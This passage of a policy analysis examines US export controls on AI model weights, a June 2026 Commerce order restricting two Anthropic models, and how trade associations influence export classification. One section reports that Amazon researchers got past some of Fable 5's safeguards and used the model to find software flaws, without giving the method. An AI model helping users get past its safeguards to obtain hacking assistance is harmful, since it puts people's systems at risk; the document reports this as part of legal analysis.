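The third row shows why a company could not classify its model just once. Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, counted toward the total, so a small update could bring the model under export control.

The next two rows apply a rule meant to stop companies from leaving another model's computation out of their count. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single model, the company had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the company had to add the operations used to train that model.

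The company could copy the 41-trillion-token version to a customer's server in India without a license if the customer and the use were acceptable. It would need a license to copy the 42-trillion-token version, which BIS would presumptively deny. The Indian customer could still use that version over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

### Published models and the moving threshold

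The publication exclusion in the last row is the same one that put the Plover's flight-planning program outside the EAR. BIS also defended it on policy grounds, because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and thought that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies could adapt open models to specialized work such as translation, and independent researchers could study the models' dangers.

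Under the exclusion, the company could lawfully post its weights online even if BIS had refused to let it send them to one Indian bank, and the bank and everyone else could then download them. Encryption rules had once produced a similar result, when Philip Karn could export a book of source code but not a disk containing the same programs. But the disk would only have saved readers from typing in the code, while publishing the weights would give everyone the same files that BIS had refused to let the bank have.

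Companies could also train an open-weight model further and keep the result private without falling under the entry, as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a separate, moving threshold, whichever was higher. The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.

The moving threshold was the entry's most original feature. Officials had to keep rewriting the limits for supercomputers as ordinary machines got faster. The threshold in entry 4E091 would have adjusted automatically, because the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. The threshold could rise as open models improved, but better training methods could not lower it.

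This made foreign availability part of the definition. In 1996 President Clinton refused to base encryption controls on whether comparable products were available abroad, but under 4E091 a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by publishing a strong model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a private model when a better one was free.

The wording did not quite fit that reasoning, because it compared operations, not abilities. Suppose matching the best open model would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations with published methods. A company with better secret methods might use 1.5 × 10²⁶ to train a model that surpassed the open one, and the entry would not cover it. This was realistic, because BIS itself believed that private developers' secret methods gave them more capability for the same computing.

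The threshold would also have been hard to apply. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* joked that comparing a private model with a published one could give a company "a headache (or nightmares)". Exporters could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to classify the model.

### Copying and computing power

A drone exporter has to deliver each aircraft, so refusing a sale keeps that aircraft from the buyer. Model weights are stored in files that can be copied. Four hundred gigabytes of weights fit on an inexpensive portable drive, and one leaked copy can supply everyone who wants it. BIS gave this as a reason for a presumption that license applications would be denied, since a single mistake could be permanent.

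A license requirement does little to prevent theft, however, because thieves would ignore it. The security conditions addressed theft more directly, but BIS could impose them only on activity that the export rules covered. A US company had to meet them to store weights in Ireland under the license exception, but not to store the same weights in Virginia, even though hackers could target either site.

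The 10²⁶ figure had a different weakness, which was that it measured a model's training compute rather than its performance. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures. The proxy works best when developers use similar methods, because more compute then generally produces a better model. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms, better design and better ways of running them.

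DeepSeek's V3 shows how poorly the training-compute threshold could reflect a model's quality. Even if all 2,048 of the H800s used to train it had run at their full advertised 8-bit speed for 60 days, they would have performed about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. V3 would have been exempt anyway because DeepSeek published the weights, but the entry would also have missed a private model of the same quality trained the same way.

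BIS could have tested models directly for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen. Such tests would have matched the reasons for the control more closely, but they would have required an existing model, whereas a company can calculate its training operations before it spends any money. Exporters would also have needed to know which tests counted and who would run them.

### Comments and withdrawal

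The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) docket contains 67 comments on the Diffusion Rule. The public argument was mostly about chips, and none of the trade associations' main requests described in the previous section concerned weights. This was probably because the entry placed little burden on their largest members. The leading American developers already kept their best weights private and sold access over the internet, and the license exception allowed them to store copies abroad.

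The comments that did address models disagreed about the main danger. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called stolen weights a "compute shortcut" for adversaries. An adversary that steals weights avoids paying for training and doesn't need the training chips that export controls are meant to deny it. IAPS wanted a simpler successor rule that would still secure important models stored abroad.

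A comment published by the Cato Institute argued that American companies need customers worldwide for revenue to fund research and for data on how people use their models. This is a stronger argument against restricting access to models than against guarding weights, since a company can get both revenue and data from customers who never have a copy of the weights.

Outside the comment process, From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* criticized the rule but praised its exemption for open models, which poorer countries can adapt cheaply to local needs. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls. Both descriptions are accurate, and BIS had knowingly accepted this tradeoff.

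BIS removed the entry in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the whole Diffusion Rule. Officials seem to have dropped it along with the chip quotas, not because they had found a particular fault in it. Weights no longer have their own entry, but BIS can still control a named model by letter, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### How other governments treat models

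The European Union regulates large models mainly through its AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must meet duties such as testing the model and reporting incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, but models that cross it do not need an export license as a result. Before the US rule appeared, CEPA's *Curbing Code* reported that the European Commission was finalizing a risk assessment on whether to control AI exports. The EU's 2025 additions to its dual-use list did not include model weights.

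Britain made a similar choice in April 2024, when its new national controls on emerging technologies covered quantum and semiconductor items, among others, but not AI models. China has listed some AI by function. In August 2020 it added technology for personalized recommendations and for AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, to its catalogue of restricted exports. The timing suggested that Beijing wanted a say in the forced sale of TikTok, whose value depended on its recommendation system.

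Other governments have reasons not to restrict publication of model weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" promote open AI. A US control on weights therefore had no obvious counterpart abroad, and developers who disliked it might have moved their work elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns of such moves and adds that they would leave governments knowing less about where models were going.

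### The debate over open weights in 2026

Published weights permanently leave the export control system because a government cannot recall every copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

Chips are an obvious candidate for export controls, because people still need hardware to run a model they have downloaded. Chip controls can limit the scale on which others use an open model, but they can't prevent its use. Just holding the invented model's 400 gigabytes of weights in memory would take at least five H20s. A small criminal group could buy or rent that many, so chip controls would hardly hinder it. A government that wanted to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents would need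 far more.

Critics of wider controls argue that withholding American models mainly helps competitors. A Just Security article accepts that export controls can buy time and protect sensitive military technology, but says they can no longer decide who leads in AI. A Lawfare commentary calls the belief that denying access keeps the United States ahead a "fallacy". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers drop controls that do not achieve their aims and keep a mix of open and private models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

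R Street Institute's *Model Panic* compares open models with open-source cryptography and asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only who can use it easily. The answer depends on how far the alternatives lag behind. Özcan and colleagues put the performance gap between the best open and closed models at about 15 percent, which supports the critics on everyday uses. The estimate is less informative about rare dangerous abilities, where a model might go from useless to useful with only a small change in its average score.

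The debate intensified after officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Companies responded with a campaign against banning open models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) raises a separate concern, that China gives the weights away and sells the products around them so that users come to depend on it, as Huawei did with telecom equipment. An export control would be a poor answer to distillation or dependence, because it governs what leaves the United States and these models come from China.

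Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the companies that a ban would be a terrible idea, but disagrees that open models should be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Another Just Security article explains why export controls would be an awkward way to impose such duties. Developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse by Americans. The article recommends judging models one by one.

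### Licensing publication

Judging models individually would probably require someone to approve each release in advance. If weights are speech, that requirement is a prior restraint. A panel of judges rejected this kind of rule for encryption code in *Bernstein*, though the opinion was later withdrawn. Entry 4E091 avoided the problem by not restricting publication.

The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than it was for source code. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers can read it and use it to exchange ideas. A person can't learn much by reading a model's 400 billion weights. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can examine and modify them, and BIS cited such research when it chose not to control open models. A court might also assume that the First Amendment applies, as Judge Richey did in Karn's case, and then ask whether the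 government is regulating what the file does or what it expresses.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Based on the *Bernstein* panel's objections, these might be clear limits on officials' discretion, a deadline for decisions, and prompt court review. A presumption of denial, like the one in 4E091, would be hard to reconcile with these protections if the government applied it to publication.

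Such protections would also help developers if courts decided that weights are not speech. A model can lose much of its value while its developer waits for an answer, and companies seeking encryption licenses in the 1990s complained most about decisions they could not predict. However, officials would have less time to find a dangerous ability, and they could not correct a mistaken approval once people had downloaded the weights.

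## Remote access as an export: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Entry 4E091 would have restricted copies of a model's weights but left foreigners free to use the model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even though customers of either model never receive the weights.

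Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, to defend computer systems.

### From the first letter to the withdrawal

The order was an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic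 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered a student in Boston on a visa and some of Anthropic's own engineers, as well as customers abroad.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, based on a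 letter that Reuters saw:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

These conditions had little to do with nationality. Anthropic also announced that it would give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable new models and set aside computing power for their tests. An export license normally determines who may receive an item, but here the license requirement helped the government negotiate how Anthropic would test and release future products, including to Americans.

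### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards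 and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, was responsible for such assessments.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. It first described the findings as a few known vulnerabilities, and later added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one. According to its own tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

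If those tests are right, the Amazon report was a weak reason to restrict Fable 5 and leave the other models alone. The government could still worry that the bypass, though small, was a sign of larger failures. Fable 5's safeguards were the main difference between the public product and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. However, Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

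### The first legal ground: emerging technology

Lutnick cited section 4817 of the 2018 export control act, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statute, as published by FindLaw, allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that a license is required, and a letter to one company fits that description.

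But the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a process set out earlier in the same section. Several departments must take part, they must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, and the public must have a chance to comment. Kessler told the committee that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but section 4817 requires the identification process first. The department could point out that it asked for comments on AI as a broad field in 2018, but it would then have to argue that naming the field was enough to identify two models that did not exist until seven years later.

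The section also forbids controls on material that sanctions law protects, which includes "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this limit as applying to sanctions but not to the export regulations, yet the 2018 act applies it to controls imposed under section 4817. Whether a chatbot or its answers count as informational material is unsettled.

The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the EAR use the stricter word "required". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier.

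Model weights fit the definition best, and BIS had put them in a technology entry in 2025. Rozenshtein agrees that weights are the easiest part of a model to control. But a control limited to weights would have affected only employees who could handle the files, including researchers Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards.

### The second ground: military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with embargoed countries and state sponsors of terrorism.

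The risk can concern either a "military-intelligence end use" or a "military-intelligence end user", such as Russia's GRU. The first covers only work on military items from specified lists, such as developing or repairing them, in support of a military intelligence service. The end-user category doesn't require a listed item, so it fits the government's concern better. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing a risk.

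The letter's breadth is harder to justify. The section lets BIS require licenses for "specific exports", and Lutnick required one for every foreign person. Earlier letters on AI chips had named destinations, such as China and Russia in Nvidia's case. The best defense of a worldwide rule is that someone in Moscow can easily open an online account that appears to belong to someone in Madrid. But the order did not restrict Americans' accounts, and a Russian agent could borrow one of those too.

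On paper, license applications would have been unlikely to succeed too, because BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That policy is appropriate for a sale to the GRU, but it would also have applied to a hospital in Toronto.

### Whether answering a prompt releases anything

Both legal grounds cover only exports, reexports and transfers within a country, so for either to apply, access to a model also had to count as one of these. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release must convey the technology or code itself.

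A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code that runs the model. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release.

BIS had also answered three companies' questions about cloud services, and the industry relied on its replies:

- **2009:** A company that rents out computing capacity is not exporting, because it ships nothing to the customer. BIS (2009) added that the company did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Unpublished manuals or technical advice could still need a license, and so could services that the company knew would help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons.
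- **2011:** BIS considered foreign nationals who administer a cloud company's systems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, discusses how the opinion treats the deemed-export rule. The provider is not the exporter of the data that customers store, so it does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator can see that data.
- **2014:** Foreign customers, including governments, could use controlled encryption software on a US server without a license, because they never downloaded it.

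The 2009 answer helps explain the worldwide shutdown, because for 17 years BIS had given cloud companies no reason to build the nationality checks that Anthropic suddenly needed.

These opinions do not settle the matter, because each responds to particular facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The customer in the 2009 case ran its own programs on its own data, whereas a Fable 5 customer gets work done by Anthropic's product. The 2014 case is closer, since customers there used software that someone else had written. BIS found no export of software, but its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) added, without explanation, that "there may be export of technology in this context". That remark is the best support for the government in any of the three opinions.

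The Harvard Law Review essay also compares a model's answers to object code, the compiled version of a program. A US company can give object code to a foreign employee in Ohio without making a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer might work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release of the model just because someone could learn about the model from them.

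This argument is persuasive for foreigners in the United States but weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. BIS (2023) also clarified that object code does count when someone passes on "access information", such as a password or decryption key that unlocks controlled software. But an Anthropic account only lets the customer send questions to a computer that holds the weights, without unlocking the weights themselves.

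The publication exclusion is another difficulty for the government, because it can put software available to anyone who pays for a subscription outside the EAR. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had arguably published it by offering it to the general public. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which few organizations could use. It would also be awkward for Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret and would not want a court to find that it had published them.

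### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government had two ways to argue that something controlled does leave the country. One is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so it could hardly deny the risk.

Distillation shows that remote access can transfer a lasting capability. Because it requires a very large number of answers from the model, it can justify limiting or investigating heavy users, but it is a poor reason to stop a translator in Lisbon from asking one question. The concern officials raised in public was hacking, not distillation.

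The other argument is that the controlled item is the individual answer. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could be "technology" if someone needs it to develop or use an item covered by the EAR, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. The existing list also offers some support, since its intrusion software entries cover certain unpublished explanations of how to build an exploit.

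Those entries are much narrower than Lutnick's order. They exempt information exchanged to fix a flaw, and License Exception ACE lets companies send most of the rest to most countries. Nearly everything Fable 5 wrote, from essays to spreadsheets, would have been outside them. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. To justify stopping every answer, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

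A broader case for the order rests on the purpose of export controls. The export lawyer Loveless says in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the controls have always covered intangible technology and are meant to restrict things with both civilian and military uses, as a powerful AI model has. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the existing rules still fit badly because what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Loveless's point is a good reason for Congress to give BIS power over remote access, but it does not show that BIS already has that power. The House evidently doubted that it did when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, though one chamber's vote cannot determine what the 2018 act means.

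### A private letter compared with a published entry

BIS could have controlled the models by adding an entry to the list, as it had done for weights. A list entry differs from an order in ways that mattered in June.

| | Letter to Anthropic | Published list entry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In force the same evening | Can also be immediate, but the entry for weights gave companies about four months |
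| Secrecy | Private; Bloomberg published the text four days later | Anyone can read the text |
| Interagency review | None, according to Kessler | The 2018 act requires it before BIS controls an emerging technology |
| Other developers | Must guess whether their models qualify | Can compare their models with the description |
| Ways to object | Apply for a license, negotiate or sue | The same, plus public comments and requests for classification |

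Speed was the strongest reason to use a letter, if the bypass really had given foreign spies a new weapon. Secrecy also had some value, since describing the weakness publicly might have helped attackers exploit it.

But private letters on chips usually concern sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and notes that it left the industry unsure what threat the government was addressing. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product under an order they could not read. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead use the temporary 0Y521 series, which would give every developer the same technical thresholds, though BIS would first have to define them.

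The letter probably influenced companies that never received it. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement became much less voluntary after Kessler warned in July, speaking to the House committee, that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. Kessler also expected more rules on model releases but doubted that more regulation meant more security.

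### Experts, allies and Congress

On June 14 more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Network defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do, and the order took away that help without disabling comparable models elsewhere. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers were asking what "normal defenders would ask AI".

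Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on June 18, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to get the requirement lifted. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

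Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against a political motive, because they show that officials were worried about more than one company. However, officials made a request to OpenAI rather than issuing an order, as they had with Anthropic.

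The shutdown raised doubts abroad about depending on American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think that is only partly feasible, because few countries can afford to train leading models. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve, since Washington cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

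### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the 2018 act. It also made the argument about informational materials. The suit showed that an export control could reach into domestic business, since Legion was a US company buying a service from another US company.

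The case could have tested whether answering a prompt is an export, but Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access. The court never ruled on whether Commerce had the authority it claimed. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that without clear rules, every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

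## How trade associations influence classification, and how much

Legion LegalTech sued alone over one order, whereas trade associations usually want to change a rule for a whole industry and mostly work outside the courts. Some of their methods can move an item to a different category. Others affect only a threshold, a license exception or the policy officials follow when reviewing applications.

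### What each channel can change

Company engineers have the most say over thresholds. They sit on BIS's technical advisory committees, where officials can ask which products a proposed number would cover, as they did for the 2023 chip thresholds. By that stage officials have usually decided to impose a control, so the committees offer little chance of getting an item off the list. Officials can also bypass the committees, as they may have done when the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 chip rule.

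Comments can affect any part of a proposed rule, but they work best on definitions and exceptions, because a company can describe a harmless transaction that the draft would block. For example, complaints about the intrusion software proposal helped produce the exemption for reporting security flaws.

But BIS often invites comments only after a rule takes effect. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. The rule took effect the day BIS issued it, and the public had a month to comment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025). Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* estimates that the rule covered 20,000 more companies in China alone. BIS suspended the rule for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi eased their trade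 dispute at a summit in October, so diplomacy explains the suspension better than the comments do.

Trade associations use studies of foreign availability and lost sales to argue for a higher threshold or a less restrictive category. These studies rarely explain the timing of rule changes. *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* (Alter, 2025) notes that people were already pointing to ample foreign supply in the 1970s.

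Congress can change any part of export controls, including an item's category. An association can draft a bill for lawmakers to introduce, though public records rarely show who wrote a particular clause. It can also ask lawmakers to drop proposed legislation. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked congressional leaders to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. Exporters would have had to certify that no American buyer wanted the chips, so the association argued that any US buyer could block a sale indefinitely just by expressing interest. It also objected that the bill would write outdated performance thresholds into law.

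Lawsuits can test whether the government may require a license at all, but they are of little use for adjusting a threshold. The plaintiffs in the cases covered here were individuals and one customer, not trade associations. Companies may hesitate to sue an agency whose licenses they need. None of the suits produced a lasting order against a control.

Alliances give an association arguments that don't depend on its members' profits. Software companies worked with civil liberties groups on encryption, and academic researchers supported security companies on intrusion software. Associations also work together, as in March 2026, when CCIA (2026), BSA, SIIA and TechNet warned the White House that labeling an American company a supply-chain risk could undermine US leadership in AI. They were objecting to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which still carried the label in November.

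### Why industry often loses

According to a common theory of lobbying, a few companies with a lot at stake organize more easily than a large public with little at stake per person. Suppose an export control costs three companies $1 billion each and gives 340 million Americans extra security worth $10 each. The country gains $400 million overall, but each company has reason to spend up to $1 billion fighting the control, while nobody else has reason to spend more than $10 defending it.

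Controls have often not become steadily looser, contrary to what this theory predicts. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War control group COCOM, finds that its lists kept growing even though leaders wanted to target only selected technologies. One reason was domestic politics. The public may not organize to defend export controls, but defense and intelligence agencies defend them as part of their work, and politicians can benefit from looking tougher than their opponents on a rival country.

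The agencies also have considerable independence. Long argues in *Export Control Policy* that theories of trade policy understate how much the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State matter in this field, relative to Congress and interest groups. An association that persuades many members of Congress may still fail to persuade the officials who write the rule.

Trade associations also have difficulty finding a position that their members share. Kim and Milner (2019) expect multinational companies to differ on many issues from domestic firms, which are much more numerous. Multinationals also have more means to influence politics, so a large company that dislikes its association's compromise can lobby alone, while a small one may have to accept it.

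### What researchers have measured

Much of the research on export control politics relies on interviews and documents. For *Trading with the Enemy*, Meijer conducted 199 interviews and used declassified records and leaked diplomatic cables to study US controls on China since 1979. He concludes that the United States had lost much of its ability to keep military-related technology from China, and that a growing number of people in Washington no longer saw a simple trade-off between security and commerce.

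Some officials formed what Meijer calls the "Run Faster" coalition, which emphasized keeping America's technological lead. According to Alter, Meijer found that businesses pushed in the same direction, mostly for economic reasons. Interviews can show what each group wanted, but they cannot easily separate the effects of two groups that wanted the same thing. Alter also warns against assuming that everyone who opposed controls put profits before security, since some officials believed freer trade was better for security.

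Leung (2023), in *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition*, statistically compared how 30 large US chip companies wrote about China and export controls in 145 reports filed with the financial regulator in 2022 and 2023. Companies that design chips but outsource manufacturing got an average of 48 percent of their 2021 revenue from China, compared with 26 percent for those that also make their own chips.

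The companies with factories wrote about China with less alarm, especially if they had announced new investment. Leung suggests this is because they could benefit from the government's effort to bring chipmaking home. But companies with and without factories discussed export controls in much the same way. This may help explain how the Semiconductor Industry Association could oppose the AI Diffusion Rule on behalf of members with different interests in China. The study measures only what companies told investors, so it cannot show whether the companies influenced the government.

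The closest statistical tests of influence concern tariffs. During the first Trump administration's trade war with China, companies could ask the government to exempt particular products, which gave researchers thousands of decisions to compare. The government keeps most export license decisions confidential, however.

Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, used these requests to study whether lobbying helped companies get relief. As the title indicates, it did for large firms. Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, linked 50,000 requests to companies' lobbying disclosures and used them to calibrate a mathematical model in which officials learn from lobbying how an exemption would affect the economy. In the model, the government set a more moderate tariff because it had this information.

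These findings make it plausible that lobbying also affects export controls, at least for individual licenses and exceptions. They are weaker evidence that lobbying affects how items are classified. An official considering a tariff exemption mainly needs economic information, which companies have, but the case for an export control may depend on secret intelligence that companies cannot see or rebut.

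### Six campaigns compared

The times in the table run from the rule or decision that started each dispute. The exceptions are drones, timed from the first US proposal to the MTCR in 2017, and encryption, timed from the 40-bit agreement of 1992.

| Case | What associations wanted | What they got | Time taken | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Easier exports | Case-by-case review for most large drones; later, no license for many small ones; no change to the MTCR | 3 years (large); 9 years (small) | The White House already wanted more drone sales |
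| Encryption | Freedom to export strong products | Nearly free export to private customers; technical reviews stayed | 7½ years | The government's key recovery plan failed |
| Satellites | Return to the Commerce list | Most commercial satellites returned, but not for export to China | Almost 16 years | The Defense Department found the risk manageable |
| Intrusion software | Withdrawal of the US proposal and a new Wassenaar text | Both, plus a broad license exception | 2½ years for the text; 6½ for the US rule | The draft would have hindered network defense |
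| Supercomputers | Repeal of the 1997 law; higher limits | A 60-day wait instead of 180; higher limits; no repeal | 3 years for the shorter wait | Ordinary computers were getting faster |
| AI chips | No country quotas; consultation before new rules | Quotas never enforced, then removed; new controls without prior comment | 4 months to non-enforcement; 22 to repeal | A new president discarded the old one's rule |

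The associations' role is clearest for intrusion software, where BIS said it backed down partly because of industry, and for the shorter waiting period for supercomputers, which the computer coalition had requested. Their role is least clear for drones, because one manufacturer had much more to gain than the others.

Moving an item to a different category took longer than changing most other parts of a control. Moving satellites required an act of Congress and then new regulations. Encryption changed category in 1996, but the Clinton administration kept most of the restrictions, and exporters gained more from the new license exceptions of 2000. An association that concentrates on getting an item onto a different list may therefore miss the rules that most affect its members.

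### Whether pressure worked without outside help

In each of these successes, other factors also favored the outcome the associations wanted. Foreign companies sold drones, encryption and satellites. A court ruled against the encryption rules months before the government relaxed them. A senior Homeland Security official warned Congress about the effects of the intrusion software proposal.

But associations also failed when some of these forces were present. Surveys found hundreds of foreign encryption products while the Clinton administration was still refusing to lift export controls on strong encryption. Bills to loosen the satellite controls failed in 2000 and 2001, while European satellite makers were taking business from American ones. In 2003 the House refused to repeal the supercomputer law, although government auditors agreed that the measure behind the limits no longer worked. Foreign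 competition seems to have helped associations, but it was not enough by itself.

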